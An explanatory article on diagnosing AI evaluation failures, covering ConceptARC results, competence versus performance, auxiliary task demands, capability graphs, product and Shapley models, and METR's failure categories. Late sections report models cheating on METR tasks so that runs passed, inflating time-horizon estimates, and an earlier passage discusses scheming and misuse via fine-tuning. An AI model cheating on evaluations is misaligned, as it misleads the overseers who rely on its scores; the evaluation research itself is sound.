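# Why a model failed an evaluation: telling a missing capability from a weak component skill

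## Why a failed evaluation has more than one explanation

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Its designers usually name it after one ability, such as abstract reasoning or programming, but the score depends on many others. To pass, a model has to understand the instructions, take in the material, carry out every step of the task and give the answer in a format the scoring program accepts. A low score does not show which of these went wrong. Developers need to know so that they can fix the right part. Anyone who cites the failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability also needs to know, especially if they use it to argue that the model is safe.

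Results on ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles, are a clear example. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep everything between them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three AI models, including OpenAI's o3. When o3 received the grids as images and could write and run Python code, it produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles. When it received the same grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, it succeeded on 75.6%. Human participants working from images got 73% right.

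The low score on images has at least two plausible explanations: o3 could not infer the rules, or it misread the pictures. Rule inference is the *target capability*, the ability ConceptARC was designed to measure. Reading the picture is an *incidental subskill*, a skill the test requires but that is not part of the target capability. Both are *components* of the test, as are applying the rule and writing out the finished grid. A *composite evaluation* is a test that a model passes only if several different skills all work. Its *bottleneck* is the component that would raise the score most if fixed.

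Beger and colleagues also asked each model to state its rule, and judged by hand whether it matched the one the puzzle's designers intended. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. So for at least a tenth of the puzzles, it had the right rule and still gave a wrong answer. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, and o3 scored only 5.6% without Python, which the models often used to run image-analysis software. These results suggest that the main difficulty is reading the pictures, but they don't prove it, because a solver with the right rule can still make mistakes in applying it. The puzzles for which o3 stated a wrong rule are not clear evidence of poor inference either, since no solver can reliably find the right rule in examples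 it has misread. Giving the model a correct description of the pictures would help to separate misreading from poor reasoning.

### Competence and performance

Accuracy overstated the models' ability at abstraction when they worked from text, though it understated that ability when they worked from images. About 27% of o3's correct grids in the text version came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on a pattern the designers had not intended. For humans the share was about 7%, though another 19% of their rules were too unclear to classify. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached it by finding the rarest numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. The numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so changing the colours could break the rule.

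Cognitive scientists describe such cases with a distinction that Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence and performance. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" so that researchers can apply the distinction to a language model without first deciding whether it knows things. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to discount language models' successes. They use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the neglected mistake of treating every failure as proof that the ability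 is missing.

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about whether failing a test shows that a child lacks the ability being tested, mostly over the false-belief test. In the version that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that in the original study none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The youngest children may not yet understand that someone can hold a false belief, but they could also fail because they lose track of the story, forget which cupboard was which, misunderstand the question or cannot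 resist pointing to where the chocolate really is.

Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, changed those other requirements. In their story an apple disappears to an unknown place, so children are less tempted to answer with its real location. The children also practised answering "where" questions by pointing to one of two pictures. With these changes, toddlers of two and a half scored above chance. More tellingly, toddlers failed again when the researchers made the practice less effective or used a story that again required them to hold back a tempting answer. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, found something similar in 230 children aged three to six. When the task no longer required the children to set aside what they themselves knew, the younger ones passed as often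 as the older ones.

The dispute is still open. Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, replied that results from other tasks that require little inhibition challenge this account. Passing the standard test is equally hard to interpret. Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020), in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, describe four- and five-year-olds who fail modified versions of the test, including versions in which the character's belief is true. Some psychologists conclude that the standard test hides a gap in the children's understanding, while others attribute the failures to the oddness of the test situation.

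Language models show a similar pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran 192 variants of the false-belief test on 17 open models, including controls in which the character sees the object move. Larger models did better on the false-belief items and worse on the controls. Using the word "thinks" in the question ("X thinks the book is in the…"), instead of asking where X goes to get the book, also raised scores on the false-belief items and lowered them on the controls. A model that associates "thinks" with being mistaken would pass many false-belief items without tracking who saw what. The researchers conclude only that this association can help or hinder the models' ability, not that the models lack it.

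### What can suppress a score

Millière and Rathkopf sort the causes that can hide a language model's competence into three kinds. The most familiar is the *auxiliary demand*, a feature of the test that requires an incidental subskill. They cite a comparison of people and models on sentences with several nested clauses, in which people had done better. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received only the task. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

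Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish a task's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the same sums into word problems adds a demand for reading.

A model can also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can vary the amount of computation without changing the question. In one test, the model had to identify what was too big in a sentence about glow sticks and mason jars, in which the writer "had to get larger jars". It gave "jars" the higher probability after a few passes, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

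Mechanisms inside the model can also interfere with each other. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) found that a network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. This is the hardest of the three explanations to fit into the idea of competence, because the interference is in the model rather than the test, and rewording the question may not remove it. Someone predicting the model's behaviour therefore has some reason to say that it cannot yet add.

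### Weaker models lose more to auxiliary demands

Hu and Frank applied this idea from research on children to language models. If a weak model scores low only because it lacks the ability, it should do equally badly on every version of the test. If auxiliary demands hide the ability, the model should do better on a less demanding version, and the gap between versions should shrink as models become stronger.

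They made two comparisons, each in two domains. The first was between free production, where the model writes the answer, and forced choice, where the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. The second was between asking the model for a judgement and reading its probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so an experimenter can check whether "every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "every child have studied" without asking the model about grammar.

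| Domain | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Gap shrinks in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (patterns of digits) | Write the missing digits | Choose among set answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning (sums with a tempting wrong answer) | Write the answer | Choose between the right and the tempting answer | No significant effect |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the likeliest next word | Read off the probability of the true next word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
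| Grammar | State which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The 13 models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and came from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. For every domain except word prediction, Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds. An accuracy of p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), and the gap is the log odds for the easier format minus those for the harder one. For example, hypothetical accuracies of 80% and 60% have log odds of 1.39 and 0.41, so the gap is 0.98. Hu and Frank show the sizes of the gaps only as points on graphs. The p-values in the table are for whether the gap changes with model size, not for how large it is.

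The pattern has exceptions. In the Pythia family the gap stayed fairly flat, which Hu and Frank tentatively attribute to much smaller amounts of training data. On grammar, Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored near chance when they had to answer a question. A second experiment supports the main result. Hu and Frank tested one OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. In both domains the ability appeared earlier on the less demanding version, so an evaluator who used only the harder version would have dated it too late.

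All these models date from before 2025, and none had undergone the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer ones. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared asking the model with reading off its probabilities on grammatical agreement in 101 languages. For the raw Gemma 3 models, in the seven languages with the most text on the web, reading off probabilities beat asking by 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters but by only 7 points at 27 billion, which fits Hu and Frank's prediction well. For the assistant versions, in the 36 languages with the least text, the gap was about 4 points at both sizes, but even reading off probabilities gave scores close to chance. Scores that low can hardly fall further when a test adds an extra demand (a *floor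 effect*), so the small gap does not show that the demand is harmless.

In the largest Gemma 4 assistant, asking the model was more accurate than reading its probabilities, by about 6 points on average. Most of that reversal came from a decline in the accuracy of the probabilities, supposedly the purer measure. Assistant training cut that accuracy from 85.6% to 76.1%, while accuracy when asked fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%.

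Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a larger reversal and tested a reason for it. Pasternak tested 17 assistant models on whether "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" or "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY" suits a given context. The small models again did much better when Pasternak read off their probabilities, but the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between the two sentences, and the best of them reached 95.3%. Pasternak's explanation is that these larger models rarely produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable as output and comparing their probabilities is noisy. If so, stranger markers should hurt results from the probabilities more than results from the answers, and they did when Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols.

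Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns therefore also imposes an auxiliary demand. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another case, on inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all", where nearly all the models scored lower when measured by probabilities than when asked questions. The finding that weaker models lose more when they have to answer a question about language has held up, but probabilities do not always give the purer measure, so an evaluator has to check which format hinders the particular model.

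### The opposite error

Auxiliary demands also let someone defending a model explain away any failure. They can blame the answer format and, if a new format doesn't help, the prompt or the time allowed. A claim that a model has an ability has no content if no possible result could count against it. Millière and Rathkopf's definition allows such claims because it refers to "ideal conditions" without listing them.

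Hu and Frank's own data include a failure that the format does not explain. On sums with a tempting wrong answer, the larger models strongly favoured that answer even when the only other option was the correct one. Some other task demand may still explain this, but anyone who proposes one needs to identify it and test it.

Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for blaming a failure on an incidental demand of the task. The demand must lower the score, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. An experiment can check the first condition by removing the demand to see whether the score rises or, as Setoh and colleagues did, by restoring it to see whether the failure returns. The investigator should say beforehand what result would count against this explanation. The second condition depends on what the ability includes. Counting, for example, is incidental to a test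 of analogy but central to a test of arithmetic. An evaluator who decides whether a demand is incidental only after seeing the score can explain away any failure.

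## Fixing the claim and dividing the task into components

Writing the claim down before running the test avoids this. Whether a component skill is incidental depends on the claim. Suppose a model answers chemistry questions well but, a few hours into a long task, forgets which samples it has already heated. Its poor memory is incidental to the claim that it knows chemistry, but not to the claim that it could run a laboratory alone, because keeping track of samples is part of that job.

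School examiners face the same problem when they decide whether to read questions aloud to a pupil who struggles with reading. Doing so removes an irrelevant obstacle on a mathematics test, but it may turn a test of reading comprehension into one of listening comprehension. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 3 Test Fairness*, a manual for American school tests, cites a professional standard that makes developers responsible for measuring the intended construct (the ability or trait a test is supposed to measure) and limiting the effect of irrelevant characteristics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that construct validity, the extent to which a test measures its construct, is especially important for abstract abilities such as "reasoning", where researchers already disagree about what language models' results show. Two evaluators who disagree about whether reasoning includes arithmetic will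 classify the same failures differently.

### Three criteria for "incidental"

One criterion, from Millière and Rathkopf, is that an incidental demand must be *conceptually independent* of the ability being tested. This suits scientific claims about what a model can do, but many abilities have no agreed definition. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an incidental demand here. Someone who thinks analogical reasoning includes applying a relation to an unfamiliar ordering could disagree,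 and more data about the models would not settle the disagreement.

*Easy repair* is a more practical criterion, under which a component is incidental if easily provided help removes the failure. One of Millière and Rathkopf's examples is a student who cannot solve a maths problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, sorts failures partly by how easily a developer could fix them. An experiment can check whether a repair works, but the criterion is not enough on its own. A calculator easily makes up for poor arithmetic, yet arithmetic is not incidental to an arithmetic test. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, also point out that techniques for getting the best performance from a model improve rapidly, so a weakness that is hard to repair now may soon be easy to repair.

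The *scenario criterion* is whether anyone in the situation at issue, such as a user, another AI system or the model itself, could supply the missing part or work around it. Balesni and colleagues note, for example, that a highly autonomous system might acquire tools its deployer never meant it to have. This criterion suits claims about what a system will do in the world, including safety claims.

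The forgetful chemistry model shows how the criteria can conflict. Suppose that a file for notes doesn't make up for its poor memory, and that someone claims the model could not help an untrained person make a dangerous substance. Its memory is a real limitation by the criterion of easy repair, but incidental by the scenario criterion, because the person can keep the records and ask about one step at a time. The scenario criterion is the right one for this claim, since the danger depends on what the person and the model can do together. If the claim is instead that the model could not make the substance by itself, its memory matters unless it could get help from elsewhere.

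Someone can supply even a component that is central to the target capability. Balesni and colleagues define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Devising the scheme is part of that ability, so a model that cannot devise one cannot scheme. But if the feared outcome is hidden vulnerabilities in critical software, a malicious person or another AI system might fine-tune the model (train it further) to carry out a plan it could not have devised. The model's inability to scheme therefore gives little assurance against that outcome.

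### Drawing a capability graph

Once the claim is fixed, the evaluator can list what the task requires. Balesni and colleagues describe most evaluations of dangerous capabilities as a four-step procedure, although evaluators rarely make every step explicit. The evaluator draws a graph of the relevant capabilities, chooses tasks that measure them, runs the tasks to estimate how likely the model is to succeed at each, and combines the estimates into a probability for the target capability. In this directed acyclic graph, each point is a capability, arrows show which capabilities depend on or influence others, and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

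An evaluator can draw a graph of a task's components by putting the target capability at the top, asking what a system must be able to do to achieve it, and repeating the question for each answer until every component is something a test can measure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight-booking agent whose task is easy to graph. The agent has to plan, which here means deciding to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and choose by cost and travel time. It also has to execute the plan, and each step involves retrieving some information and combining it with what the agent already has. In the graph, booking a suitable flight depends on planning and execution, and execution depends on retrieving and combining information. Filling in the payment form also belongs in the graph, but it is incidental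 if the claim is only that the agent chooses flights well.

The evaluator also has to record how the components combine. Some tasks need every component (psychometricians call these conjunctive), while in others one component can make up for another. If two components work independently with probabilities p and q, a task that needs both succeeds with probability pq, and a task that needs only one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, that is 9% when the task needs both and 91% when either is enough. Perfecting the weak component would raise the 9% to 90%, but the 91% only to 100%. On the ConceptARC puzzles, for example, o3 could partly make up for its trouble reading the pictures by using image-analysis software.

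Balesni and colleagues say that a graph must include every capability that could let the system cause harm in the setting at issue, and that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that it does. Leaving out a component the task needs makes the predicted success rate too high, while leaving out another way of doing the task makes it too low.

### The product model

Suppose a task needs five components, and that whether one of them works on a given attempt has no bearing on whether the others do. The probability of success is then the product of their separate probabilities:

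P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Perfecting component i replaces pᵢ with 1, so it multiplies the score by 1/pᵢ. An improvement from pᵢ to some higher value qᵢ multiplies it by qᵢ/pᵢ. (When the components are many steps of equal difficulty, the same multiplication gives a formula for how success falls with task length.)

Suppose a model understands the instructions with probability 0.95, reads the material correctly with probability 0.9, recalls the necessary facts with probability 0.9, uses its tools correctly with probability 0.95 and makes a workable plan with probability 0.1. It succeeds 7.3% of the time. Perfect planning would raise that to 73.1%, while perfecting the other four components would raise it only to 10%. Planning is the bottleneck, and a model can score 7% even if it does everything else well.

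The diagnosis is harder when two components are weak. The last column of the table shows the same model with its tool use lowered from 0.95 to 0.1.

| Components perfected | Score if only planning is weak | Score if planning and tool use are weak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Recalling facts | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| Tool use | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Planning | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Planning and tool use | 77% | 77% |

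With two weak components, perfecting either one still multiplies the score by ten but adds only about 7 percentage points. Perfecting the other afterwards adds about 69. An evaluator who repairs one component at a time could easily miss both. On a test of 20 tasks, the unrepaired model would have an 86% chance of solving none, and a 20% chance even after a perfect repair of its planning, so the evaluator might conclude that planning was not the problem. Repairing pairs of components as well as single ones guards against this mistake. Comparing ratios of scores instead of differences does too, if there are enough successes to estimate a ratio.

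### Testing the assumptions

Probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) divides an agent's success into finding a correct answer at some point in the run and then submitting it. The success rate equals the probability of finding a correct answer times the probability of submitting one *given that the agent has found it*. No assumption is necessary, because a correct submission has to be among the answers the agent found. An evaluator does assume independence when they measure each component in a separate test and expect it to work just as often when the rest of the task has gone well.

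In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether multiplying the success rates on separate subtasks predicts success on a whole chain. They gave 19 models chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, and also tested the subtasks one at a time. For chains of 20, multiplying the separate rates predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. (Both figures leave out two groups of chains, including some that no model ever completed.) One explanation is that successes are correlated, because a model that can handle the early subtasks in a service can usually handle the later ones too. But part of the gap may come from the grading. The grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, and half of the successful runs made 14 calls or fewer, so models did not have to complete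 all 20 subtasks one by one. The result is good evidence against multiplying the rates, but it does not measure how strongly the errors were correlated.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose two steps both succeed if a hidden condition holds and both fail if it doesn't. If the condition holds 10% of the time, each step succeeds 10% of the time and so does the whole task, whereas the product model would predict 1%.

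Some conclusions hold even if the components' failures are not independent. If a task needs every component, its success rate cannot exceed that of the weakest one, so the model with poor planning cannot score above 10% until its planning improves. Once its planning is perfect, its score must lie between 70% and 90%, however the remaining errors are correlated. The upper limit is 90% because two of the remaining components succeed only that often, and the lower limit is 70% because the failure rates of the four remaining components add up to 30%. The diagnosis of a single severe bottleneck is therefore fairly robust. Correlation makes diagnosis harder when two components are weak. If planning and tool use succeed on the same tenth of the tasks, perfecting either one alone does not raise the score.

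A component can also work less well inside a long task than it does alone. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have left that chance at 86%. By editing the record of earlier turns, the researchers found two causes. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Recent models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. The effect of earlier errors matters mainly when a model can still recover from a mistake, because if a single mistake fails the task, later errors can't change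 the result.

The simple product also does not account for self-correction. A model that notices a wrong step and repairs it will succeed more often than the product predicts, but agents do not always correct their errors when they have the chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed. In 31%, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded, so these figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves. They do show that noticing an error and repairing it are separate components, and a graph should include both.

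Retries help more on a multi-step task if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task of k steps, each with a small success probability p, and an agent that can make B attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. These approximations hold when B is large and success is still unlikely. With two steps, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 10,000 if failures erase progress and about 1 in 200 if they don't.

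Those formulas give every attempt at a step the same chance of success, but real failures often recur on the same tasks. The weakest model in the tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 68.5% of its attempts. If it had had that chance on every task, it would have passed 99.7% of tasks at least once in five tries and only 15% all five times. It actually passed 42% all five times, and no model passed more than 92.3% at least once. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Altered versions of the agent then tried each of these tasks eight more times, and 76 remained unsolved. A task with a one-in-ten chance of success would go unsolved in sixteen tries about 19% of the time, so sixteen failures do not prove that the agent cannot solve a task. But retries evidently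 help little with most of these tasks, which suggests that the agent lacks something they require.

Alternative routes also make the product too low. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined a method that divides a task into milestones, starts the agent from each milestone in turn and multiplies the success rates. They compared its predictions with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The true success rate fell outside the predicted range for only one task when success meant reaching every milestone in order, but for seven when it meant only a correct final answer. Under the second criterion, the method consistently underestimated success. They had deliberately chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another, so the error would probably be larger for tasks with many reasonable starting points, such as debugging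 a large program. Routes missing from the graph are therefore the main concern when an evaluator uses the product to argue that a system is unlikely to complete a dangerous task.

### Sharing credit when components interact

When components interact, the gain from improving one depends on the state of the others. In the example with two weak components, perfecting planning raises the score by about 7 points if tool use is still poor and by about 69 once tool use has been improved. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, is the average gain from improving a component, taken over every order in which the improvements could be made. Here planning comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (6.9 + 69.3)/2, or 38.1 points. Tool use has the same value, and together the two account for the whole rise from 0.8% to 77%.

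For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the score when only those components have the improvement. The factorial factor is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this to agents with separate modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four modules and replaced it with the model under test in every combination of modules. Four modules give 16 combinations, and each further module doubles the number.

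*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tools had a Shapley value of +0.177 for Llama 3.1 8B and planning instructions had a value of −0.029. The planning instructions therefore lowered this model's score on average, but this does not mean that the questions require no planning or that the model cannot plan. The effect of an addition also varied with the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the much larger 70B version's score by the same amount, although Liu ran this comparison only once.

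A Shapley value is also not a guide to what to repair next, because it averages over combinations that a developer may never use, while the next repair starts from the current system. In the model with two weak components, planning and tool use each have a Shapley value of 38.1 points, but repairing either one first adds only about 7 points.

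## Finding and sorting the failures in transcripts

A capability graph shows only where a run could fail, so evaluators find the actual failures by reading *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote, what it did and the results. They usually find the earliest decisive error in each failed run and then classify it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several such errors, they blame the earliest. Their definition leaves the steps before the error unchanged but lets the analyst correct later ones too. It therefore identifies where a run first went wrong, but not whether the same agent would have succeeded if it had continued from the corrected step.

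It helps to look for the earliest error because later ones are often its consequences. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of mistakes in software engineering and computer use. But AI judges classed only 35% of these as new errors, compared with 69% of the reasoning mistakes. A developer who counted every error might work on the agent's command syntax when the cause was a false belief several steps earlier.

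The method does not suit every run. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, because those failures built up gradually.

### METR's three categories

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily further elicitation would remove them. *Elicitation* means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to perform as well as it can. The evaluator works on development tasks and holds back test tasks for the final score. In the table, the *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in.

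| Category | Defining property | Examples | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to the underlying capability; a small fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
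| Real failure | No obvious fix, and no clear sign that the model could easily learn the skill | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Try in good faith to remove it by training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget; its browser misreads some websites | Fix it without tailoring the agent to these tasks, or decide to patch it | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise leave it as a failure |

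The evaluator keeps working on the development tasks until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or until they have dealt with the five main causes and new types appear in their place. A third party can then read the test transcripts to check that each run counted as a failure should have been.

METR also suggests treating a failure that comes from a model's habits as spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a spurious problem, presumably because one standing instruction could correct it. The problem is real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much of its budget an approach will use.

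METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three categories are natural groups. METR also warned that misclassified failures can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

The categories sort failures by how hard they are to repair, so the evaluator needs a second label to identify the missing component. For example, trouble using earlier information counts as a real failure even when the claim being tested is only that the model knows chemistry. Counting a run as a success because its error was spurious also assumes that the model would have done everything after the error correctly. That is a sensible precaution for someone trying not to underestimate a dangerous model, but it can hide a second weakness that would show up if the evaluator patched the error and let the run continue.

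### How evaluators have sorted failures since

In November 2025 METR read many failed runs by an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures looked genuine, but others occurred because a task was ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Dropping 7 faulty tasks from a set of 170 raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a small change compared with the 95% confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR described the procedure as "highly biased" because it had examined only failures, which meant that faults that let a bad run pass would go unnoticed.

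Successes need sorting too, because some may come from cheating. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by the same model as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon by about an hour. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a much larger effect for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, though the higher estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable. Under either scoring rule, it remains unknown whether the model could have done those tasks honestly.

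Many benchmarks record only how a run ended. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, sorts failed runs into those that stopped too early with most of the work done, those that gave up and those that used all 50 steps. In one run that stopped too early, GPT-5.4 reported the right fare and arrival time for a ride but didn't press the final "Request" button to book it. Under METR's scheme, this failure would be spurious if the model was waiting for approval, but real if it had lost track of the goal. Automatic rules can also mislabel runs, and *iOSWorld* notes that its rule for detecting loops flags harmless repeated scrolling.

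Other classifications come closer to naming component skills. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the first mistake was most often an error of reasoning or planning (46%). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that computer-use agents can operate an interface and write code but fail mainly at tracking information, timing their actions, learning a field's procedures, checking their work and staying on course. In one booking task, a pop-up keeps moving while the agent decides what to do. METR's guidelines treat sensitivity to clock time as a bug if it creates an unintended difficulty that people don't face, so whether slowness is a weakness here depends on whether the claim about the agent covers tasks done in real time.

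The fault may also lie outside the model. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, a list of 14 types of failure drawn from more than 1,600 transcripts of multi-agent systems. In these systems, poor coordination and design flaws did as much harm as individual models' errors.

Even a careful label may not identify the cause of a failure. *UltraHorizon* (2025) lists possible causes for each pattern of failure. For example, an agent that settles too soon on one hypothesis may be stuck in a habit or weak at planning.

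### Why counts of first errors mislead

Once every failed run has a label, an evaluator naturally counts the labels and fixes the most common failure. Suppose a task has two steps and, of 100 runs, 80 fail at step one, 15 fail at step two and 5 pass.

| | Runs that reach it | Runs that fail there | Share of all failures | Failure rate among runs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step one | 100 | 80 | 84% | 80% |
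| Step two | 20 | 15 | 16% | 75% |

Suppose an agent fails step one in 80 of 100 runs, then fails step two in 15 of the 20 runs that reach it. Step one accounts for 84% of the first errors, about five times as many as step two, but the agent is almost equally bad at both steps. Step two causes few first errors because few runs get that far. If a developer repairs step one completely, all 100 runs will reach step two, and if three quarters still fail there, only 25 will pass. That repair would remove about 21% of the failures, not 84%. Repairing step two alone would give a 20% success rate.

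Dividing the failures at each step by the number of runs that reach it corrects the most obvious part of this bias. But few runs reach the later steps, so the rates there are uncertain. If 5 of the 20 runs that reach step two succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 11% to 47%. Those 20 runs are also not a random sample. If they got past step one because their tasks were easier, the success rate at step two could be well below 25% once step one is repaired. Repairing step one and rerunning the tasks deals with both problems, because all the runs then reach step two.

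Zhang and colleagues' definition has the same limitation. It lets the analyst correct step two as well, so all 80 runs that fail at step one have their decisive error there. If the agent itself continued from a corrected step one, about 60 of the 80 would still fail.

### Automating the search

Reading transcripts is slow. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The researchers then tested whether a language model, given the log of a failed run, could name the agent responsible and the step containing the decisive error. The best results, mostly with GPT-4o, were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step. On the shorter logs, random guessing found the right step 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than that when it read the whole log at once.

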